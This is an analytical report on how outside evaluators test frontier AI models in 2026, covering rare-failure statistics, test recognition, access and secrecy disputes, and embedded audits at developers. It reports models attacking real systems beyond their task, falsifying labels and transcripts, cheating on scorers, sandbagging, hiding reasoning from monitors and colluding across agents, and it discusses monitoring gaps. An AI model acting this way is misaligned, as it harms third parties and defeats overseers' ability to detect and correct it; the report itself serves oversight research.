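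The rate also seems to depend on other details of the test. UK AISI published its own report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September. The Next Web gave the result as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. Neither 12% nor 29.2% measures how often Astra would do this for ordinary customers, but both figures show that the model can behave this way.

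In separate tests, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted to. Its testers could read the raw chain of thought. In its account of these tests, OpenAI does not give their length or mention access to Astra's weights or training data. OpenAI does report that Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version and could read the chain of thought on two of them.

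| Model | Time for government testers | What they received | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Limited, according to the institutes | Versions not yet released | Hacking ability near or somewhat above that of earlier models |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026 | Findings published six days after the announcement | Two successive versions | First model to complete the 32-step network attack |
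| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not given in OpenAI's account | A version not yet released, with its raw chain of thought | Unauthorised attacks in 12% of simulated runs, or 0.4% with clearer instructions |

### Behaviour that happens once in 10,000 runs

A capability test can succeed with very few runs, because a model that takes over a network once has shown that it can. Tests of behaviour often need many more. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in one of every 10,000 runs, and each run is independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next. The chance that an evaluator sees it at least once in *n* runs is

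1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

If a problem occurs once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who makes 1,000 runs has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 runs. A developer that makes a million runs a day inside the company should expect about 100 cases every day.

Time and computing power determine whether 30,000 runs are possible. If each run takes an hour and the evaluator can do 100 at once, all 30,000 take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, which fits within the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409. An evaluator with only three days could finish 7,200 runs and would have about a 51% chance of seeing the behaviour.

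An evaluator that sees no failures in *n* runs can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3 divided by *n*. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for that developer.

Apollo's work on Astra shows how a small test can miss a rare behaviour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs were enough to detect the behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, but with the same number Apollo would have had only about a 16% chance of catching it even once in Astra. Apollo also made 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and found no falsified labels. That result is still compatible with up to 150 cases in a million runs.

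Developers can study rare behaviour using tasks from their own staff. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, using another model to simulate software tools' responses. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider with a random sample of 1,000 of these tasks would expect fewer than one case from Astra and between one and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, too few to tell which model was safer.

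These calculations assume that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. If the model misbehaves only when a certain kind of task goes wrong, repeating a different task 30,000 times will never reveal it. But an evaluator who knows where to look may need far fewer runs. If the behaviour happens once in 100 runs under certain conditions, about 300 runs under those conditions give a 95% chance of seeing it. Incident records and the developer's own test results can help evaluators find such conditions, so this information can make up for a shortage of time.

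### When a model recognises a test

A behavioural test shows how a model will act in ordinary use only if the model acts the same way when it is tested. A driving examiner who watches a learner stop at every red light has good evidence that the learner knows the rule, but weaker evidence about how the learner will drive alone. Evaluators face the same problem with a model that can tell a test from ordinary use.

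Apollo found that in 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, and 51% at the highest, Astra wrote in its chain of thought that it might be in a test. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, did so in 28% of samples at the first setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether it was safe or unsafe, because Astra recognised so many tests and the evaluation was so short.

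Evaluators can correct for a model's recognising tests by counting only the runs in which it did not, provided those runs resemble the others. Suppose a model recognises the test in half of 10,000 runs, behaves perfectly in all of those, and misbehaves 17 times in the other half. Counting only the second half gives a rate of 17 in 5,000, or 0.34%, twice the rate over all the runs. But the model might recognise exactly those tests that offer the strongest temptation to misbehave, and the remaining runs would then be weak evidence of how it handles temptation.

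Evaluators also can't be sure how many tests a model has recognised, since it may recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI reports that Astra has much more control over its chain of thought than earlier models and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Evaluators should therefore treat the number of times a model writes that it suspects a test as a minimum.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the institute's hacking exercises might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that no real system was at risk, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. The institute did not dismiss the results for this reason, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts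 of their environment were simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

This problem affects capability tests less. A model that succeeds has shown the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. Failure is harder to interpret because a model could underperform on purpose, and Astra was able to do this undetected when OpenAI instructed it to. DSIT made a similar distinction when it presented the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, saying that the report shows what systems can do in controlled tests and does not assess real-world risk.

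OpenAI replayed real tasks to make its test more like ordinary use, but Astra's chain of thought still showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had written that it suspected a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own coding work, but weaker evidence of how often Astra misbehaves in other settings.

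Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need white-box access because a model may recognise a test without revealing this in its text. Studying the model's internals might show that recognition. Casper and colleagues caution that researchers have thoroughly explained only small parts of what models do, and that extending such work to whole models is an open problem. White-box access would give evaluators more evidence, but they could not yet rely on it to establish whether a model has recognised a test.

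### Why developers limit access

The most serious reason is the risk of theft. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can fine-tune it to remove most of its trained refusals. The developer can't recall the copy. This risk grows with the model's abilities. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety rules, and the company now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts even its own staff's access to them.

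A version supplied for testing may be more dangerous than the product. OpenAI says the institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off and a live internet connection, to measure its full ability under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. An evaluator with weak security would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted such a version. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI described changes it had made to the security of its evaluations and said some work remained.

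Trade secrets are another concern. Training methods, data and safeguard designs may be very valuable to a competitor, and details of the safeguards could also help an attacker. Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a real danger but doubt that evaluators are the main source. Developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers, who take what they know with them. Casper and colleagues think that, with suitable controls, outside evaluators could pose about the same risk as employees.

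Developers also have a commercial interest in saying that deep access is unnecessary. While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for source code alone than for white-box access in general, because a model's abilities lie mainly in its weights and not in the code that runs it.

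Long evaluations can delay a release. In the institute's tests, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a month's delay could use up a significant part of a developer's lead. Testing earlier checkpoints would let evaluators prepare their tools before the final version arrives, although they would still have to repeat the most important tests on it. UK AISI has recommended testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including after release, when outsiders may produce new software that improves the model's performance.

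Some restrictions are unrelated to these reasons. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked for new models to be withheld from British testers, and better security at the institute would not have restored its access.

### Possible compromises

Evaluators can study a model's internals without receiving a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe a research API that lets evaluators run their analyses on the real model, on the developer's computers, and get back the results. They call this "de facto white-box" access. The API has to restrict what it returns because, although a small subset of the weights would probably do no harm, certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct part of the model. The developer therefore needs a way to object to a request, but someone else has to decide whether the objection is justified. Otherwise, the developer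 could call any awkward request a security risk.

Evaluators could also write and correct their tests on a mock version of the model and data, to which they would have full access. The developer would then run the finished tests on the real system. This protects the weights well, but following up a surprising result is slow because each new test has to go through the developer.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions to a developer's computers, the developer can read them and might train its next model to answer them. That model's score would then rise without any improvement in its general behaviour. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a workable system has to protect both sides. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise call for safeguards for evaluators as well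 as for the developer's data when outsiders study a model's internals remotely. A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a computer chip, could run the test without showing the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator. However, running a very large model this way is difficult, and both sides would have to trust the chip's maker.

The most sensitive material may be easier to inspect on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues point out that physical controls there can be stronger than those on a remote connection, although visitors may come across secrets unrelated to their work.

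Apollo Research suggests that an independent third party could review sensitive internals to assess claims about scheming, and publish only its conclusion. A scheming model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The developer knows far more about its own training, but a specialist could gain experience of scheming by working with several developers. Readers would not see the evidence, so they would need good reasons to trust the reviewer's independence and skill.

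Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one the developer releases. The developer could give them a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. If evaluators had a trustworthy way to get the same kind of code from the weights in use, they could later compare the two. The fingerprint would not cover filters, instructions or tools, which the developer can change on the day of release.

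## Political direction, secrecy and mistakes of public evaluators

Secure computers and remote access can settle many disputes between an evaluator and a developer, but a public evaluator also depends on governments, which can decide what it tests and publishes. In 2026 Britain learned that a foreign government could also affect which models its institute received. That summer the institute made a serious mistake, which its separation from developers did not prevent.

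### The models withheld from Britain

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one source, that in June 2026 two White House offices wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners at first. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. That month's export-control dispute over Anthropic's models worried other countries' institutes. In Yoo's *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026), the head of South Korea's institute said that their delegates, meeting in Seoul, had asked for earlier access to relevant American information before Washington took such steps again.

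Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Its announcement said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, wrote to the Commons business committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models", which is a more modest claim than having access to all of them.

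Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter establish that the institute did not have the model, but the explanation comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A Greek summary of the report, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The next day a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that neither company would comment and that the White House did not reply.

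Three sources, including an official in each government, are fairly good evidence that the White House made the request, but weaker evidence that the request explains the absence of Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic has not given a reason. The American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The institute did get GPT-6 Astra before release, but American agencies might have finished testing it by then.

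The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had changed its mind. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech that Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" for the institute, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so "retain" was consistent with the government's earlier position. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying.

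Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports and may not match the actual gap in testing. Mythos 5.1 had been out for more than three weeks when Politico published its story. Narayan named only one of the models under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and there seems to be no public confirmation that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

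### The American reason and the British worry

The senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. This makes sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because a few weeks' head start would let American agencies repair their systems before the model could leak from a partner.

According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, British officials told the Financial Times that they feared this was part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software as American ones, so a delay that helps American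 defenders can leave British institutions exposed for longer.

The United States would also lose a second opinion. Security experts widely cited the British institute's findings on the first Mythos model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A short American head start would preserve most of that benefit, because the institute could still test the model before release. If the American review lasted until release day, the institute could only warn people about a model already in use.

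### Could a British statute have changed the outcome?

A British right of access would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, because product laws usually apply when a company sells something in the country, and Anthropic was not offering this model in Britain. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* raised a similar doubt about an earlier Mythos model. CMS found it unclear whether the EU's AI Act would cover a model that the developer had blocked in the EU, even if someone used it to attack computers there. On 10 September Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5 rather than 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

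A statute would have more effect on a model that the developer wanted to sell in Britain, because it could forbid the sale until the institute had tested the model. As far as anyone has reported, the White House made a request in September rather than a legal order, so a company could have cited British law as a reason to refuse. It could also have satisfied both governments by launching later in Britain, after the American review. British customers would have had to wait, but the institute would have tested the model before they could buy it.

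In practice, an American export-control order would override all of this. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the June directive as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". Under such an order, Anthropic would break American law by showing the model to British testers, even in California.

Agreements between the institutes have not solved the problem either. According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. The White House still made its request two years later.

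A government can steer its own evaluator directly. British ministers narrowed their institute's remit in 2025 by announcing the change, and they can also change its leaders. Adam Beaumont was the director in December 2025, and de Zoete held the post by September 2026. The American center has lost its directors even faster. There seems to be no public evidence that a politician in either country has altered a test result, though such evidence would be hard to find where the tests are secret.

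### The unpublished American framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary testing framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration discussed it with companies the next day. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), relying on Axios, reports that the framework applies only to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. By 9 September the administration had declined to publish the framework, and prominent organisations on the left and right had written to ask for it, according to Semafor. No public version seems to have appeared during the autumn.

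There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A hacking test may contain working attacks on real software or point to flaws that nobody has repaired. A biological test may reveal the hardest steps in making a weapon. Test questions also lose their value once they leak to developers. In 2024 UK AISI argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national-security information into their tests. They could hardly use secret intelligence this way if they had to publish every test. Even the threshold for passing may need protection, because a developer could adjust a model to fall just below it.

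These reasons for secrecy apply to the questions, the threshold and some of the results, but not to the government's procedure. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing which official makes a decision, how long a company has to respond, or whether it can appeal.

In a letter of 3 August, five Senate Democrats asked the administration for most of this information (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked whether independent experts could help develop the benchmark and how a company could challenge a decision with technical evidence. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could divide the framework in the same way, publishing the procedure and keeping the test material in a classified annex.

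The June suspension of Anthropic's models shows the problem with unpublished standards. The government cited a national-security concern, which people later described as a narrow jailbreak. The British institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a jailbreak alone can't explain why these models were treated as exceptional. Officials may have known of something more serious, or they may have overreacted to an ordinary weakness. Without a published standard, other developers couldn't tell what to fix to avoid a similar suspension. The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable flaw or an unacceptable capability.

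They also argued that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models, citing the share price of one Chinese laboratory, which roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but a business that lost a model overnight would have an obvious motive to look for a supplier that Washington can't shut off.

Secrecy can also hide favouritism. In August, sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that get early access to their strongest models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary. Early access can be very valuable to a company. If the government rejects one company and approves its competitor, neither the rejected company nor the public can check whether security was the reason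 unless they know the criteria.

Governments can publish results about dangerous abilities without publishing the attacks. In July 2026 the British institute and the American center released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without including attack instructions. It found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking, as AISI reports. But if publication is optional, a government may be more willing to release a result that makes its own companies look good. One report is not enough to show that this happened, and the British institute has also published unflattering results about American models.

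When the public can't see the evidence, outsiders with security clearance can check some of it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, examines secret material and publishes reports with sensitive passages removed. The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's classified work. A second cleared team could repeat a sample of the NSA's tests. The public would still have to trust people it could not question, but the first team's mistakes would be more likely to be found.

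### The institute's accident in July 2026

The British institute published an unusually detailed account of one of its own failures. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Researchers had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks. They had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations online.

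In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had no such cases in 44 runs. The share of Mythos 5 runs with these actions, about a fifth, is not a reliable estimate of how often the model does this. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online.

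Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute also stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It notified GitHub, the website where much of the activity took place, and contacted other people affected. According to Cyber Daily, it made the accident public on 4 August. It also released a 35-page technical report, which Pinsent Masons describes.

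The agents had begun these actions on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, which makes the hour less reassuring. The institute had no live monitoring designed for this evaluation, and its general security system raised the alarm only afterwards. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions.

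The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its own research had given it reasons to reconsider. In April an agent in one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. On 21 July, a week before the alert, the institute reported cheating by models in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. An agent that cheats on a test won't necessarily attack strangers, but these findings made it less safe to assume that agents would stay within their task.

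In August the institute promised to tighten controls on network access and to use monitoring that could block an agent during a test. Researchers would have to justify any internet access, and would check in advance that an agent could solve the task in the intended way. The institute also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It reported its progress on 1 October and three weeks later published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

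### Who reviews the evaluator?

Almost everything the public knows about the accident comes from the institute. Its candour about its own errors makes the account more believable, but even an honest organisation can miss causes that an outsider would see. The institute said it planned to have METR review the accident independently, and that the two were still working out the review's scope. No review seems to have been published by early December.

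METR has the necessary expertise, but the institute is one of its donors, chose it for this review and helped decide what it would examine. A developer that commissions its own evaluation has the same ties to its evaluator.

Aviation has a more independent arrangement. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch belongs to the Department for Transport, but the law protects its investigations from interference and requires it to publish its final reports. Its purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. A similar unit for AI could investigate the institute as well as the developers, but it would need its own specialists, who are scarce.

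Parliament can also question the institute, though not always quickly. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute but had received no confirmation until that week. The institute had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. The accident may explain part of the delay, since the institute spent August dealing with it. De Zoete appeared before the committee in October. By convention, however, British civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their direction, so a committee may not hear the director's personal view of a government decision.

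### Safeguards at other public bodies

Britain already has public bodies whose work regularly embarrasses the government that pays for them. The National Audit Office examines government spending, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official economic forecasts. Parliament has given both bodies legal protections that the AI Security Institute lacks.

| | National Audit Office | OBR | AI Security Institute |
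| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term of its head | Ten years, not renewable | Up to five years, renewable once | No term set by statute |
| Dismissal of its head | Requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament | Requires the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee | A decision for the government |
| Publication | Reports its findings to the House of Commons | Must publish its forecasts and lay them before Parliament | No statutory duty |
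| Outside review | A parliamentary commission appoints its auditor | At least once every five years, by law | The institute arranges its own |

A director with a long, fixed term has less reason to please ministers, especially if they can't offer a second one. Ten years may be too long in AI, where an expert's knowledge can go out of date quickly, so the OBR's five-year term seems a better model. Ministers could still cut the institute's budget or remit.

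Legal protection also depends on enforcement. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

An organisation that is independent of ministers can still face consequences for its mistakes. In November 2025 people could read the OBR's Budget forecast online before the chancellor delivered her speech. The OBR's non-executive members investigated, with advice from a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned. The OBR had chosen its own investigators, as the AI Security Institute did, but they published an explanation of the failure within a week.

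A publication duty would have to be more flexible for AI tests than for economic forecasts. A statute could require the institute to publish its main findings by a deadline, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. A reviewer with security clearance, appointed by Parliament, could check that officials had not used this exception to hide an embarrassing result. The statute could also require the institute to list the major models it had been unable to test, so that Parliament would not need to rely on anonymous officials to learn that a government or developer had withheld a model.

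None of these safeguards would have given the institute Mythos 5.1, and the list might offend the developers on whose consent it depends.

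## What evaluators see when they work inside a company

The AI Security Institute has to wait for developers to send it their models. In 2026 private evaluators began working in the developers' own offices. The argument for this rests on four claims: serious risks can arise while a company is training a model or using it internally; these risks depend on the company's systems and conduct as well as on the model; nobody can judge those systems and that conduct from outside; and they change too quickly for a single visit to be enough. If these claims are true, an evaluator who tests only finished models will miss a large part of the danger, however good the tests are.

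### Danger before release

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest evidence that a model can do harm before the public can use it. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected something like it. Other developers had similar incidents. Models that Anthropic was testing broke into the systems of three organisations. Charnock and colleagues recount August reports that a Meta model reached the internet from a badly configured test and compromised another company's systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

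Training can also change a model in ways that a tester who receives only the final version has little chance of discovering, let alone explaining. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3, which found that the model wrote about being in a test in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. They also cite an error Anthropic found in its own training. In 8% of episodes, the model's reward had depended partly on what it wrote in its working notes, which can teach a model to keep incriminating reasoning out of them.

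But the break-ins all happened during hacking tests, when staff had set the models to attack something, so they are weaker evidence of what models do when they write a company's ordinary software. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's study of internal risks at four developers. The study found that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run for their own purposes without permission, but that they were also "comically bad" at key parts of the process. Customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it. The evidence therefore shows that serious harm can begin inside a company, but not that most serious harm will begin there.

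### The company around the model

About 1,200 AI agents took part in the events that led to the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Together, the agents reached some goals that none could have reached alone, so an evaluator with a single copy of the model would probably not have seen this behaviour.

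A fault in the test had made the task impossible for many of the agents. The British institute's accident that month involved a similar problem. The agents at OpenAI looked for a way to cheat, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The same models might have caused no trouble if the tasks had worked and the agents had been properly separated.

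A company's own figures may not reveal such problems. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the hacking tests in which the attack began. An evaluator would need to know which kinds of work such a figure covers.

Until evaluators can establish how a model will behave in any setting, they need to know about the setting it works in as well as the model itself. A gap in the monitoring would matter much less if the model reliably refused to attack strangers, and outsiders can test whether it refuses. But models often recognise tests, and small changes in instructions can greatly change their behaviour, as the British institute found with GPT-6 Astra.

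### Three weeks at Anthropic

David Rein of METR was the first evaluator to examine such a setting from inside. He spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026, testing part of the system the company uses to monitor and restrain its internal AI agents. Anthropic had described much of this system in a published report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, so Rein could compare the description with the system itself.

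METR (2026) says that Anthropic gave the evaluator substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and that Anthropic's staff answered his questions throughout. He found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report.

One person could cover only a subset of the systems. Rein's published findings concern what the monitoring covered and how well it detected bad behaviour, but not whether an alarm would reach someone with the authority to act, or how quickly. Charnock and colleagues also point out that, in its public account, METR mentions no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a problem.

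METR published a short account in March, with some sensitive details removed, and gave more detail in its later report on internal risks, which did not need Anthropic's approval. The exercise was a pilot, voluntary for both sides, and Anthropic could prepare for it. It is good evidence that an outsider can find real faults quickly, but weaker evidence that the remaining systems are sound.

### Six days at OpenAI

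The second assessment followed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, went to OpenAI on 29 July to work out why the agents had done it. They planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first so that it could answer questions about its data and then so that it could give them a fuller set of records. This brought the total to six days.

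OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, limiting it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the evaluators had seven specific questions to answer. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but no independent judgement on whether OpenAI's response was adequate. OpenAI published its own report, which METR did not see in advance or check.

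The evaluators received extensive material, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work with the raw chains of thought. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. Three people reading for six days would each have had to finish about 72 very long transcripts a day, so the evaluators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free.

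OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except an agreed description of its scope and terms. METR had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations for intellectual property reasons, and METR paraphrased some of the others. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report says so.

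METR also admits that it worried the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell how much the need for future invitations influenced the report.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies addressed the causes. This could take weeks or months, although a narrower inquiry, such as the six-day one at OpenAI, could establish the basic facts sooner.

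### Could a developer send records or copies instead?

METR said one of the faults at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues use this to argue that some risks are very hard to judge from outside.

A developer could reply that it can share what it knows without having evaluators work inside the company. It could send them its logs, policies and incident reports, and build a replica of its monitoring for them to attack over a secure connection. Tlaie and Farrell, and Bucknall and colleagues, propose protections that could help keep both sides' secrets. METR's study of four developers used a detailed written questionnaire to obtain facts that were not in public documents.

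Somebody has to confirm that a replica matches the original. Developers constantly give their agents new tools and permissions, and the replica would have to include every relevant change. Keeping it up to date would risk mistakes, and Charnock and colleagues suspect that it might even be more work for the developer than hosting an evaluator on site. Remote access has its own security risk, because it sends passwords and other credentials over the internet to an evaluator whose network may be easier to break into.

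Records can also be incomplete or false. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts at OpenAI, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed. Working in OpenAI's offices didn't solve this, since the team still relied on data that OpenAI had collected for it, but being there let the team question the people who had assembled the data. For example, METR had thought that a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned on its third visit that it was an agent's name, though a video call might have cleared this up just as well.

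Charnock and colleagues accept that an embedded evaluator could in theory work remotely, with the same access as an employee who works from home. They prefer offices because developers can protect sensitive systems better there, and because staff may mention a worry in conversation that they would never put in a document. But staff may become more guarded when an evaluator sits nearby, or move awkward discussions to a channel the evaluator can't read.

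Evaluators can therefore judge at least some of these risks without working in the company's building. The claim that "nobody can judge these risks from outside" is much more convincing about evaluators who see only what the company has selected, since they can't request a record that they don't know exists. Having access like an employee's matters more than working on site, but working on site makes it easier for a cautious company to grant that access.

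### One visit or many?

Anthropic fixed one of the faults within 24 hours of Rein finding it, which made part of his assessment out of date. A new model or a change in agents' permissions could make a reassuring finding out of date just as quickly. UK AISI had already recommended testing models repeatedly for a similar reason, and a developer's internal systems change more often than its models do.

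If evaluators spend three weeks in every 13 at a company, and a weakness appears at a random time during the ten-week gap, they will return five weeks later on average. With one three-week visit a year, the average rises to more than 24 weeks. The agents at OpenAI set up their main message board on 8 July and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July. Even evaluators who visited quarterly would probably have missed the attack, though they might have found the weaknesses behind it beforehand.

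The best alternative to a permanent team is to call evaluators in when something important changes, such as when a much more capable model arrives or a safeguard fails. This would use scarce staff where they are most needed. But usually only the developer would know about such a change, so evaluators would depend on it to call them. Unannounced visits would reduce this dependence and let evaluators see the company on an ordinary day. However, they are hard to arrange because visitors need security checks, company computers and someone to supervise them.

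A permanent team would not catch everything either. OpenAI had many of its own staff on site in July, and its monitoring still missed the attack. Evaluators who stay for years may also grow too comfortable with the people around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who are not embedded should periodically review the team's findings. They still favour a continuous presence, because the team already knows the systems when an incident occurs and can check whether a repair has lasted.

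### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, an outside team with ongoing access and desks in the company's offices. Anthropic would be able to remove material from the team's reports if it was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not merely because it was unfavourable. An unfavourable finding could easily be commercially sensitive too, for example if it showed that a safeguard fails.

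Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea without committing their companies to it.

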